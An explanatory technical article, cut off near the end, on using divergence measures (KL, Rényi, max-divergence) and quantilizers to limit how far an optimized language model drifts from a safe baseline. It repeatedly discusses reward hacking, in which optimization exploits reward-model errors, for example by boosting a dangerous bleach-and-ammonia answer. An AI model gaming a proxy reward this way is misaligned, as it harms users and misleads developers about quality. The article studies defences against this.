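# KL, Rényi and max-divergence as limits on how far an AI system may be optimized away from a safe baseline

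## Background: a safe baseline, an optimizer and the distance between them

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every output it could produce. Developers usually shift this distribution towards outputs with a high reward, a numerical score for quality, either by training the model further or by sampling several outputs and keeping the one that scores best. A divergence limit caps the size of this shift. The developer chooses a baseline distribution, P, whose behaviour people already trust or which at least rarely causes harm. The optimizer then searches for a better distribution, Q, called the optimized policy. The divergence D(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P and must stay within a fixed limit.

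Information theory supplies a family of such numbers, ranging from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is an average over outputs, to max-divergence, which depends only on the output whose probability has grown by the largest factor. Two distributions can be close in KL divergence but far apart in max-divergence, usually because of a few rare outputs. If the baseline is trustworthy, its harmful outputs are among the rare ones.

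### Why limit the distance at all

The usual reason to keep an optimizer near its baseline is that the reward is an imperfect proxy for what people want. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) studies Best-of-N, a simple optimizer that draws N outputs from a reference model and returns the one that a learned reward model rates highest. The paper assumes that the reward model is accurate on typical outputs of the reference model, because it was trained on those, but its accuracy on other outputs is unknown. As N grows, Best-of-N becomes more likely to pick outputs that the reward model overrates, and true quality can fall while the score keeps rising, which is called reward hacking. Outputs that are improbable under the reference model are the most prone to this, so even someone who cares only about quality has a reason to stay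 near that model.

A second difficulty is that nobody has a complete definition of harm. This makes it hard to subtract a penalty for harmful outputs from the reward, and a learned harm detector would be one more proxy for the optimizer to exploit. A distance limit doesn't require such a definition. Let H be the set of all harmful outputs. If P(H) is small and Q is close to P in a suitable sense, then Q(H) is small too. The argument does require a figure for P(H), or at least good grounds for believing that it is low.

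Such grounds sometimes come from how the baseline was built. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) want to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted works in its training data. Their baseline for a given novel is a model that never had access to it. Substantial similarity to the novel is hard to define, but such a model would produce a substantially similar text only by accident, with a probability that they expect in most settings to shrink exponentially with the novel's length. No comparable construction exists for harms such as bad medical advice, so the belief that the baseline's harm rate is low has to rest on testing, long use or assumption.

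### The density ratio and its averages

All the divergences below are summaries of one quantity, the density ratio r(y) = Q(y)/P(y), which is how many times likelier the output y is under the optimized policy than under the baseline. A ratio of 1 means no change. The formulas are for a finite set of outputs, with ln for the natural logarithm and Σ for a sum over all outputs; van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, extend the Rényi family, including KL and max-divergence, to continuous spaces. (Their P is the distribution called Q here, and the other way round.)

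KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, with outputs weighted by how often Q produces them:

D_KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln( Q(y)/P(y) )

Max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio:

D_∞(Q‖P) = ln max Q(y)/P(y)

The max-divergence is the same whether the maximum is taken over single outputs or over events, which are sets of outputs. The ratio Q(E)/P(E) for an event E is a weighted average of the ratios for the outputs in E, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A max-divergence of ε therefore means that Q(E) is at most e^ε times P(E) for every event E, including events nobody thought to check.

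Between these two lies the Rényi divergence of order α, defined for α above 0 and different from 1:

D_α(Q‖P) = 1/(α−1) × ln Σ Q(y)^α P(y)^(1−α)

For α above 1, e raised to the power D_α is a power mean of the density ratio under Q. To compute it, one raises each ratio to the power α−1, averages over Q's outputs, and takes the (α−1)-th root. A higher order α gives large ratios more weight. As α falls towards 1, the power mean approaches the geometric mean, whose logarithm is the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is the arithmetic mean, and as α grows without limit it approaches the largest ratio.

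Chi-squared divergence is the variance of the density ratio under the baseline:

χ²(Q‖P) = Σ (Q(y)−P(y))² / P(y)

The χ² divergence is equivalent to the Rényi divergence of order 2, since D_2 = ln(1 + χ²). A limit on one converts exactly into a limit on the other, though the numbers can be quite different because χ² has no logarithm.

The last measure, the hockey-stick divergence, has a threshold M of at least 1. *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2026) defines it as the largest excess, over all events, of one probability over a multiple of the other. In the present notation:

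E_M(Q‖P) = max over events E of [ Q(E) − M × P(E) ]

The event that attains the maximum is the set of all outputs whose ratio is above M. The measure sums, over these outputs, the probability in excess of M × P(y). At M = 1 it equals the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event.

### Three outputs worked by hand

Suppose a user asks how to clean a bathroom, and the model has only three possible answers: a plain correct one, a detailed correct one, and a confident one that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. The reward is higher for detailed and confident answers. After some optimization, the probabilities are as follows.

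| Output | Baseline P | Optimized Q | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.700 | 0.350 | 0.5 |
| Detailed | 0.299 | 0.598 | 2 |
| Dangerous | 0.001 | 0.052 | 52 |

The KL divergence has one term per output. The plain answer contributes 0.350 × ln 0.5 = −0.243, the detailed one 0.598 × ln 2 = 0.415, and the dangerous one 0.052 × ln 52 = 0.205, for a total of 0.377. More than half of the positive part comes from the harmless move towards detail. The dangerous answer becomes 52 times as likely, but the divergence counts only the logarithm of that increase, with a weight of about one in twenty.

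For chi-squared, the same three contributions are 0.175, 0.299 and 2.601, for a total of 3.075, and the dangerous answer supplies about 85% of it. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is ln 4.075 = 1.405. At order 5 the two correct answers contribute almost nothing to the sum, and the divergence is 3.212. Max-divergence is ln 52 = 3.951, and the correct answers don't affect it. In terms of power means, the "typical" density ratio is 1.46 at order 1, 4.08 at order 2, 24.8 at order 5 and 52 at infinite order.

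The hockey-stick divergence at M = 10 is 0.052 − 10 × 0.001 = 0.042. It is 0.050 at M = 2, 0.350 at M = 1, and zero for all M ≥ 52.

These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, so dividing by 0.693 gives a KL divergence of 0.544 bits and a max-divergence of 5.70 bits. Bits are convenient for max-divergence because a limit of k bits allows any output to become up to 2^k times as likely as under the baseline, so even 10 bits allows a factor of 1,024. Chi-squared and the hockey-stick divergence are not logarithms and need no conversion.

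### The ordering, and how wide the gaps can be

The example rises steadily from 0.377 to 3.951, and this is no accident of the numbers. As van Erven and Harremoës prove, the Rényi divergence never falls as α rises. The reason is the same one that puts a geometric mean below an arithmetic mean and an arithmetic mean below the maximum. They also show that D_2 never exceeds χ², so that

D_KL ≤ D_2 ≤ χ², and D_2 ≤ D_∞.

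An upper limit on Rényi divergence of one order therefore also applies to every lower order. For example, a developer who keeps max-divergence under 1 nat also keeps KL under 1 nat.

The converse is false, since KL can be finite when the Rényi divergence of every order above 1 is infinite. Van Erven and Harremoës give an example on the real line. In this notation, Q has density e^(−2|x|) and P is the standard normal distribution. Far from zero, the density ratio Q/P grows roughly like e^(x²/2). Its logarithm grows only like x², and Q produces large values of x rarely enough that the average of the logarithm under Q is finite. But any positive power of the ratio, however small, grows faster than Q declines, so its average is infinite. A finite KL budget therefore does not guarantee any upper limit on the density ratio.

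At the opposite extreme, every positive order gives the same divergence. If Q is P restricted to some event A and rescaled, every output in A has the same ratio, 1/P(A), so the divergence is −ln P(A) at every order. In the example, dropping the plain answer and keeping the other two in proportion gives Q = (0, 0.997, 0.003), with a ratio of 3.33 for both remaining answers and a divergence of 1.20 nats. Van Erven and Harremoës show that, infinite divergences aside, the order matters in every other case. How much the choice of divergence matters depends on how uneven the ratios are.

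Merging outputs into coarser categories never increases a Rényi divergence of any order. Grouping the three answers into "dangerous" and "correct" lowers the KL divergence from 0.377 to 0.156 and leaves max-divergence at 3.951. Bounds on the probability of a single harmful event start from this two-category comparison.

### Which way round

Of these divergences, only total variation (the hockey-stick divergence at M = 1) and the Rényi divergence of order 1/2 are symmetric in general. Swapping P and Q in the example changes the results considerably.

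| Divergence | D(Q‖P), nats | D(P‖Q), nats |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.377 | 0.274 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.405 | 0.438 |
| Rényi, order 5 | 3.212 | 0.604 |
| Max-divergence | 3.951 | 0.693 |

The plain answer has the largest ratio in the right-hand column, as it is twice as likely under P as under Q. The dangerous answer has a ratio of only 1/52 and contributes just −0.004 to the reversed KL divergence. A developer who monitored the reversed max-divergence would see 0.693 and conclude that no answer's probability had changed by more than a factor of two, even though the dangerous answer is 52 times as likely under Q as under P.

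The two directions of the divergence differ more sharply when one distribution gives an outcome zero probability. If Q produces something that P never produces, D(Q‖P) is infinite at order 1 and every order above it. If Q never produces something that P does, D(Q‖P) stays finite and D(P‖Q) becomes infinite. D(Q‖P) is the natural choice for safety, because the developer fears new kinds of behaviour and may well want the system to drop old ones.

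### Where the worst-case form comes from

The use of max-divergence as a guarantee comes from research on databases. A trusted server holds sensitive records and answers an analyst's questions about them, adding random noise so that the answers reveal little about any one person. In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues defined "little" precisely in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. For any two databases that differ in a single row, and for every possible transcript of questions and answers, the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two databases must lie between −ε and ε. They called this ε-indistinguishability, and it was named differential privacy slightly later.

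Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in the journal version of the paper, restate the condition for datasets that are neighbours in the sense that one contains the data of exactly one additional person. For every pair of neighbours x and x′ and every event S,

Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(x′) ∈ S)

where M is the randomized procedure that produces the answer (and has nothing to do with the hockey-stick threshold). An old survey technique meets the condition. Each respondent answers an embarrassing yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε/(e^ε+1) and falsely otherwise. With ε = ln 3 that means the truth three times out of four. A "yes" is then three times likelier from someone for whom it is true than from someone for whom it is false, and no reply can be more revealing than that.

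Cryptographers would ordinarily have accepted a small total variation distance. Dwork and colleagues reject it with an example. Suppose the server publishes each person's full record with probability 0.001. In a database of 10,000 people, it exposes ten people on average every time it runs, even though adding or removing one person changes the probability of any event by at most 0.001. They call this a "lottery" philosophy and find it unpalatable. Max-divergence detects the problem because an output that contains Alice's record has probability zero when she is not in the database, which makes the ratio of probabilities infinite.

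The same insensitivity to rare events worries people who deploy AI systems, although the analogy is looser than it appears. Part of the objection to the lottery is that it sacrifices particular individuals. A developer may instead care about the overall rate of harm, in which case an increase of 0.001 is negligible if the baseline rate is 0.01 and disastrous if it is one in a million.

### The small allowance, δ

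A limit on every ratio rules out some procedures that seem reasonable, such as adding Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. Suppose the true count changes by one when a person joins the database, and the noise has variance R. The ratio between the probabilities of noise x and noise x+1 is then e^(x/R + 1/(2R)). This ratio grows without limit as x grows, so no finite ε covers every outcome, even though very large values of x almost never occur.

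Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2006), in *Our Data, Ourselves*, therefore added a second parameter to the condition. In the notation used here the relaxed version, an (ε, δ) bound, is

Q(E) ≤ e^ε P(E) + δ for every event E.

For Gaussian noise of variance R, the ratio stays within e^ε up to the point x = εR − 1/2, and δ bounds the probability of noise beyond that point. A variance of 2 ln(2/δ)/ε² is enough for ε up to 1. With ε = 1 and δ of one in a million, the variance is about 29, which gives a standard deviation of about 5.4 on a count that may run to thousands.

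With δ in the condition, checking single outputs is no longer enough. Suppose a thousand outputs each have probability 0.001 under Q and zero under P. Each one satisfies the condition with δ = 0.001, but together they make up all of Q. Dwork and colleagues therefore point out that a version of the condition stated only for individual outcomes should not include δ.

The (ε, δ) bound is equivalent to a limit on the hockey-stick divergence. Subtracting e^ε P(E) from both sides shows that the largest excess at the threshold e^ε must be at most δ, and *Privacy Amplification of Iterative Algorithms via Contraction Coefficients* (2020) states the equivalence as a theorem. One can also fix δ and solve for ε. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) treats the result as a smoothed max-divergence, which is the logarithm of the largest ratio that remains after subtracting δ from the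 optimized system's probability of each event. In the bathroom example, an allowance of 0.042 reduces the dangerous answer's probability from 0.052 to 0.010, which is ten times its baseline probability, and the smoothed max-divergence drops from ln 52 to ln 10. The drop is large because the allowance leaves out most of the probability of the very output that was the concern. The usual advice in privacy is to keep δ far below one divided by the number of people in the database. A safety limit needs a δ far below the rate of harm it is meant to preserve.

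### From neighbouring datasets to a baseline and an optimized policy

The privacy inequality can be applied to AI outputs by replacing the procedure run on two neighbouring datasets with an optimized policy on the left and a baseline on the right. Vyas and colleagues do this for copyright. They call a model "k-near access-free" if, for every prompt and every protected work, its distribution over outputs is within k bits of the distribution of a safe model trained without that work. Their definition allows any divergence, but they concentrate on max-divergence and KL, with logarithms to base 2.

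"On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models" distinguishes its near access-free condition from differential privacy. Differential privacy, applied to training, restricts the model itself, so a network whose weights encode the entire training set would violate it. The near access-free condition restricts only outputs, and the same network could satisfy it as long as it never emits the protected material. The sensible size of the budget also differs, because a few leaked bits about someone's medical record can be a serious breach, whereas a few bits of a novel are not a copy of it. Safety limits also apply to outputs, as in the copyright case, but there is no general rule for the size of their budget, which depends on how rare the harm is under the safe baseline.

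Differential privacy bounds the probability ratio on both sides, whereas a safety limit usually keeps only the upper bound, Q(E) ≤ e^ε P(E). The privacy inequality holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets in either order, so moving from one to the other can neither raise an event's probability above e^ε times its old value nor lower it below e^(−ε) times that value. Both bounds make sense for privacy because the absence of an answer can reveal as much as its presence. In a safety limit, the lower bound would forbid the optimizer from eliminating the bleach-and-ammonia answer, because lowering its probability from 0.001 to zero changes the logarithm by an infinite amount.

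Even without the lower half, the upper half gives some protection to good habits, such as a warning that the baseline reliably gives, because omitting the warning is itself an event to which the limit applies. If the baseline omits it once in a thousand answers and no ratio may exceed 52, the optimized policy omits it at most 5.2% of the time. But if the baseline gives the warning only half the time, a maximum ratio of 2 already allows the optimized policy never to give it.

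## The case for limiting the average: KL divergence

A language model has too many possible outputs for a developer to find the largest density ratio by checking each one. KL divergence is easier to estimate because it is an average over the optimized policy's own outputs, and a sample is enough to estimate an average. The developer draws an answer from Q, adds up the log-probabilities Q assigns to its tokens (the word fragments the model produces one at a time), and subtracts the same sum under P. The mean of this difference over many answers estimates the KL divergence. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the number of possible sequences rules out an exact calculation, so training programs rely on estimates of this kind.

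In the bathroom example, a plain answer gives a reading of −0.693, a detailed one 0.693 and the dangerous one 3.951. Their average under Q is 0.377, the exact KL divergence. A single reading has a standard deviation of 1.06, so the mean of a thousand answers has a standard error of about 0.03. Many developers prefer a less noisy estimator, K3. With u = P(y)/Q(y), its reading is u − 1 − ln u, which is never negative. Its average is also the KL divergence, because u averages 1 under Q if Q can still produce everything P can. The three readings become 0.307, 0.193 and 2.970, and the standard deviation falls to 0.61.

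The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the estimate also splits into one term per token, and the training program can penalize each token separately. This doesn't ensure that the change is spread evenly across tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers training without an answer key, where the reward is agreement with the majority of the model's own attempts. Changing the whole chain of reasoning incurs a penalty at every token, while changing only the final answer earns the same reward and incurs a penalty at only a few tokens. The paper concludes that a tokenwise KL penalty favours concentrating the shift on the final answer. Its proof is informal, but the same reasoning applies to any limit on a sum, since the optimizer can use the whole allowance on one term.

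### The comparison with total variation

Another argument for KL is safety. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) call KL a "safety-conscious" way of staying near a baseline. If an action is very improbable under the baseline but fairly probable under the optimized policy, the KL penalty is high, whereas measures based on the difference between the two probabilities can remain small.

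Suppose the optimizer takes 0.05 of probability away from the plain bathroom answer. Total variation is 0.05 whether that probability moves to the detailed answer or the dangerous one, but moving it to the detailed answer adds 0.006 nats of KL divergence, while moving it to the dangerous answer adds 0.152, about 26 times as much.

Cohen and colleagues prove a worse result for a limit on total variation: the only actions that become likelier than under the baseline are those that are optimal for the reward. If an inferior action had become likelier, the optimizer could move a little of its probability to a better action. Removing that probability reduces the total variation distance by the amount moved, and adding it to the better action increases the distance by no more than that. The new policy would therefore stay within the limit and get more reward, so the old policy was not optimal.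 If the reward is highest for mixing bleach with ammonia, all the probability that the limit allows the optimizer to move goes to that answer, however trustworthy the baseline is.

A finite KL divergence also rules out anything that is impossible under the baseline, but this rarely helps with language models, because they normally give every token at least a tiny probability. For them, it matters more how much a shift toward very unlikely outputs adds to the divergence, and this grows only with the logarithm of the outputs' rarity. If the dangerous answer had a baseline probability of one in a million, moving 0.05 of probability to it would give a KL divergence of 0.49 nats, only about three times the figure for a baseline probability of one in a thousand.

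### The optimum, and its largest ratio

Most training programs set no hard KL budget. They maximize the average reward minus a penalty, which is the KL divergence times a weight β. Writing U(y) for the reward of output y, the objective is

J(Q) = Σ Q(y) U(y) − β D_KL(Q‖P)

The solution is an exponential tilt of the baseline:

Q*(y) = P(y) e^(U(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ P(y) e^(U(y)/β)

To check this, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives U(y) = β ln(Q*(y)/P(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this expression into the objective turns it into

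J(Q) = β ln Z − β D_KL(Q‖Q*)

The first term doesn't depend on Q. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when Q equals Q* and positive otherwise, so only Q* maximizes the objective. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, notes that maximizing reward under a hard KL budget has a solution of the same form, with β chosen so that the policy uses the whole budget.

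The tilt also limits the largest density ratio. For any output, ln(Q*(y)/P(y)) equals U(y)/β − ln Z. Because the exponential function is convex, ln Z is at least the baseline's mean reward divided by β. Therefore

D_∞(Q*‖P) ≤ (largest reward − baseline's mean reward) / β

With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.25, the right-hand side is at most 4, so no output becomes more than e^4 (about 55) times as likely as under the baseline. If the baseline already earns 0.5 on average, the maximum is e^2 (about 7.4). The bound holds however wrong the reward is, as long as the reward stays within its range. Probably the best argument for KL as a safety measure is that the optimum under a penalty on an average also satisfies a worst-case limit.

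How useful the limit is depends on β. Suppose a faulty reward model gives the three bathroom answers scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.

| Output | Reward | Baseline P | Q* at β = 0.25 | Q* at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.510 | 0.018 |
| Detailed | 0.7 | 0.299 | 0.485 | 0.418 |
| Dangerous | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.564 |

At β = 0.25, the dangerous answer is 5.4 times as likely as before, close to the bound of 5.8. At β = 0.05, it is 564 times as likely, well below the bound of about 6,600, and users receive it more than half the time.

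Privacy researchers know the formula for Q* as the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007. In that setting, the score U measures how well a possible answer fits a confidential database. If changing one person's data changes any score by at most Δ, then it changes e^(U/β) and Z by a factor of at most e^(Δ/β) each, and the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/β). A designer can often keep Δ small by choosing a score to which each person contributes little. The safety bound instead compares Q* with the baseline, which the formula produces when every output has the same score. The relevant change is therefore the reward's whole rise above its baseline average.

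### How much reward the penalty allows

In May 2026 a group at Apple published an exact formula for the reward gained at the optimum. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, average the expression for U(y) above, once under Q* and once under P, and subtract. The term with Z cancels, leaving

gain in mean reward = β × [ D_KL(Q*‖P) + D_KL(P‖Q*) ]

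The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which adds KL in both directions. For the bathroom answers at β = 0.25, the two KL terms are 0.082 and 0.076. A quarter of their sum is 0.039, and the mean reward rises by that amount, from 0.560 to about 0.600.

Earlier work used the rule of thumb that reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh derived this as an upper limit, √(2σ²·KL), for rewards that are sub-Gaussian under the baseline, meaning their tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with variance σ². Monteiro Paes and colleagues present their formula as disproving the square-root scaling. That seems too strong. If rewards follow a bell curve exactly, the tilt moves their mean by σ²/β and doesn't change their spread. KL is then σ²/(2β²) in both directions, and the new formula and the old rule both give a gain of σ²/β. The rule is also approximately right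 for any reward with finite variance when the tilt is slight. It must eventually fail for a bounded reward, because the gain levels off while the square root continues to grow.

The gain also equals the covariance, under the baseline, between the reward and e^(U/β)/Z, so a developer can estimate it before any training by sampling from the baseline and scoring the samples. In the paper's tests, fewer than a thousand samples per prompt were typically enough, though small values of β require more because a few high-scoring samples dominate the estimate.

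The same mathematics explains reward hacking. Let N(y) be the proxy reward's score for output y minus the true score. Optimizing the proxy gives each output the probability it would have had under the true reward, multiplied by e^(N(y)/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. An error common to all outputs cancels out, but an error on a single output changes its odds against the others. Suppose the bleach-and-ammonia answer deserves a score of 0 and gets 1, while the other two scores are right. At β = 0.25, its odds against the correct answers are too high by a factor of e^4, about 55. At β = 0.05, the factor is e^20, about 485 million. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the effect of a given error grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

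In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained models against an imperfect proxy for a "gold" reward, which stood in for human preferences. As KL from the starting model grew, the proxy score kept rising, roughly with the square root of KL, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

One remedy is to average several reward models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, for bounded rewards, averaging n models shrinks the loss from using a proxy in proportion to 1/√n, if the models' errors average out to zero. They leave systematic errors to future work. Reward models trained on similar data may well share errors, which averaging would not remove.

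### Trained policies are not the optimum

The bound on the largest ratio applies only to Q*, and training may produce a different policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the theoretical maximum reward with the reward earned by two common reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) became the standard method for training on human feedback, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) scores each answer against others the model gives to the same prompt. On a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter model and a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, both algorithms earned substantially less than the maximum at every KL divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. Best-of-N came close to the maximum throughout. A policy that earns less than the maximum for its KL divergence is not Q*, so the theorem does not limit its ratios.

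A nearly optimal policy can still violate the bound by a large factor. The rewritten objective shows that a policy Q scores β D_KL(Q‖Q*) lower than the optimal policy Q*. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, β = 0.25, and some output has a probability of one in a billion under Q*. A policy that raises this probability to 0.0003 and otherwise copies Q* scores less than 0.001 below the optimum. The output is then 300,000 times as likely as under Q* and at least 5,000 times as likely as under the baseline, while the bound limits Q* to 55 times the baseline probability.

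Measuring the finished model's KL divergence wouldn't reveal the problem either. This output adds at most 0.005 nats to the divergence, while the sampling error in a case like the bathroom example is about 0.01 nats even with ten thousand answers.

The bound also requires a bounded reward, but Mroueh points out that most reward models end in a linear layer, whose output is unbounded. Developers can restore the bound for Q* by clipping the scores to a fixed range. Without clipping, heavy-tailed reward errors can defeat a KL penalty entirely, as a later section explains.

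Choosing β is also hard in practice. In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues found that a fixed penalty per token became negligible once the system discovered a strategy with a high enough reward. When they raised the penalty enough to stop this, the system learned nothing. They replaced the penalty with a hard budget. For each token, the network mixes its proposed distribution with the baseline in the proportion that meets a target KL divergence, then deducts the logarithm of the chosen token's density ratio from the remaining budget. A true KL limit is therefore feasible, at least for conversations of a few hundred tokens, like those they tested. With this limit, the developer knows the KL divergence but has no more control over single outputs than with the penalty.

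### KL penalties in current training

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained with KL regularization, but practice has since divided. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the original recipe as a reward learned from human preferences combined with a KL penalty towards a reference model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, kept the penalty but moved it from the reward into the loss, the quantity that training minimizes directly. Several newer variants also keep it, including *iGRPO* (2026) and *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026), and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) calls it a key ingredient of such training.

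Others have weakened or dropped the KL penalty, mostly for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sets β to zero, citing evidence that models do better without the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, keeps a KL term in the objective but varies its strength by domain, and reports that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can improve results. This makes some sense, because a program that checks answers leaves less room for reward error than a learned model of human preferences. But the resulting model may still move away from its baseline in other respects.

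Experiments on the KL penalty have given mixed results. *APO* (2025) trained an image-and-text model both with and without the penalty. Without it, the model learned faster and scored higher on a visual mathematics test for most of the run, but its reasoning later deteriorated and it did worse on general benchmarks. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the only reward came at the end of a task. However, the models started from scratch, and the KL term measured distance from the recent version of the policy that had generated the training data. The experiment is therefore evidence that KL steadies training, but it did not test whether KL preserves a trusted baseline.

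Shah and colleagues tested variants of the penalty on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. An accurate estimate of KL doesn't guarantee that training reduces KL. Training was stable with K3 in the loss, as in GRPO, but they show that K3's gradient for each token is that of the reversed divergence, D(P‖Q). This is the wrong direction for safety, because the dangerous bathroom answer hardly affects the reversed divergence. The popular form of the penalty therefore largely lacks the property that Cohen and colleagues praise. Adding the plain log-ratio to the reward gives the correct gradient on average, and at β = 0.05 it improved one model's accuracy on science questions, which were outside its mathematical training, by a relative 19%. *DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the K3 estimator differently, by reweighting each token according to how much its probability has changed since the model generated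 the sample.

With both stable versions, Shah and colleagues found that lower values of β led to higher performance. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the general bound on the optimum's density ratio is e^20, about 485 million, at β = 0.05 and e, about 2.7, at β = 1. Developers who tune β for performance will therefore tend towards values at which the worst-case guarantee is very weak. A small penalty can keep training stable when developers save time by using samples from much earlier versions of the model, but Shah and colleagues note that regularly resetting the reference model can close the performance gap between runs with and without KL. Each reset replaces the baseline with a partly optimized model, so the penalty measures only how far the policy has moved since the last reset, and the policy's distance from the model the developer originally trusted can grow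 without limit.

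## The case for limiting every event: density ratios and max-divergence

The exact optimum under a KL penalty has a limited density ratio, but a trained policy may not. A developer who wants that guarantee can impose it directly, by requiring that no output become more than e^ε times as likely as under the baseline. The max-divergence is then at most ε, and for every event E

Q(E) = Σ Q(y) ≤ Σ e^ε P(y) = e^ε P(E),

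where both sums run over the outputs in E. That is the whole proof, and it never uses a description of E. The bound therefore holds for every harmful set at once, including one that people recognize as harmful only after deployment. It also covers harms that nobody could find by reading the output, such as a well-hidden flaw in a long program.

Limiting max-divergence is the weakest requirement that holds all events to one fixed factor, because single outputs are events too.

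How much protection the factor gives depends on the harm's baseline probability. Under a limit of 10 bits (a factor of 1,024), a harm with a baseline probability of one in a billion has a probability of at most about one in a million. If the baseline probability is one in a thousand, the bound exceeds 1 and so gives no protection.

The output with the largest ratio may never appear in a sample, so the limit has to come from how the policy is constructed.

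### Quantilizers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, announced one such construction in *New paper* (2015). The paper, by Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, starts with an agent that maximizes a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) that omits something its operators care about. If such an agent is told to make money on the stock market, it has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

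Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks the available actions by utility and picks at random from the top of the ranking. The "top" is a share q of the baseline's probability. Let A be the set of best-ranked actions whose baseline probabilities add up to q. Then

Q(y) = P(y)/q for y in A, and Q(y) = 0 otherwise.

If the cutoff for the top fraction q falls partway through an action's probability, the quantilizer uses only the part within that fraction. A program can approximate a quantilizer by drawing many outputs from the baseline, ranking them by score and choosing one at random from the top fraction q.

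With the faulty rewards from the earlier bathroom example (0.5, 0.7 and 1), a quantilizer with q = 0.3 never gives the plain answer and gives the dangerous one 0.33% of the time. With q = 0.1, it gives the dangerous answer 1% of the time. A maximizer would give it every time.

Now let c(y) be a hidden cost that the utility function ignores. It must never be negative, and its average under the baseline must be at most C. Since Q(y) is at most P(y)/q for every action,

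Σ Q(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(y) c(y) ≤ C/q.

A quantilizer that picks from the best tenth of the baseline therefore has an expected cost at most ten times the baseline's, whatever cost c measures. The event bound is the special case in which c is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for the rest.

### Why no other policy has a better guarantee

Ryan Carey's post *when to use quantilization* (2019) recounts Taylor's second theorem, that no other strategy can guarantee more than quantilization. The theorem assumes that an adversary who knows the policy chooses the hidden cost, which can be any non-negative cost whose average under the baseline is at most C.

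The adversary maximizes a given policy's expected cost by putting the entire cost on the action with the largest density ratio. If the baseline takes that action with probability p, the action's cost can be C/p. A policy that makes the action r times as likely has an expected cost of (r × p) × (C/p) = rC. So the worst-case expected cost of any policy is C times its largest density ratio.

To keep this at or below C/q, a policy must keep every ratio at or below 1/q. No policy within that cap has a higher expected utility than the q-quantilizer, which raises the best action's ratio to the cap, then the next best action's, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

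The best value of q maximizes expected utility minus C/q, and it can be very sensitive to C. For the bathroom answers, copying the baseline is best if C is above about 0.06, q = 0.3 is best if C is between 0.0003 and 0.06, and giving the dangerous answer every time is best if C is below 0.0003. If the dangerous answer has a true harm of 1 and the others do no harm, C is 0.001 and the quantilizer behaves sensibly. A developer who estimated C at 0.0002 would end up with the same policy as a maximizer. The theorem takes C as given, and a modest sample from the baseline is likely to miss a rare but severe harm.

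Assuming an adversary is also pessimistic, because real costs don't usually concentrate on the action the policy favours most. Where costs are spread more evenly, another policy may well do better. But the assumption isn't pessimistic enough in one respect, because it leaves out hidden benefits. If the plain answer has an advantage that the reward doesn't measure, a quantilizer that drops that answer loses the advantage. Measuring cost from the best possible outcome keeps it non-negative, but makes C larger and the guarantee weaker.

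### Bits of selection

Every action that a quantilizer can take has the same density ratio, 1/q, so its Rényi divergence from the baseline is log(1/q) at every positive order. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 has applied 10 bits of selection by any of these measures.

The equality is exact only if the cut falls between two actions. With q = 0.1 in the bathroom example, the dangerous answer has a ratio of 10 but the detailed one only 3.3, because the quantilizer uses only a third of the detailed answer's baseline probability. The max-divergence is therefore 2.30 nats, while the KL divergence is 1.21 nats. When the actions are long texts, each has a tiny probability, so the difference is negligible.

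The figure is also for a single choice among whole outputs or plans. If an agent quantilizes at every step instead, each step adds another log(1/q).

### Staying close to many baselines at once

A quantilizer needs one trusted baseline. The near access-free condition of Vyas and colleagues has a separate one for every protected work C, and the deployed model p has to stay near all of them. With max-divergence as the measure, the condition for every prompt x and every output y that p can produce is

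log₂ ( p(y|x) / safe_C(y|x) ) ≤ k.

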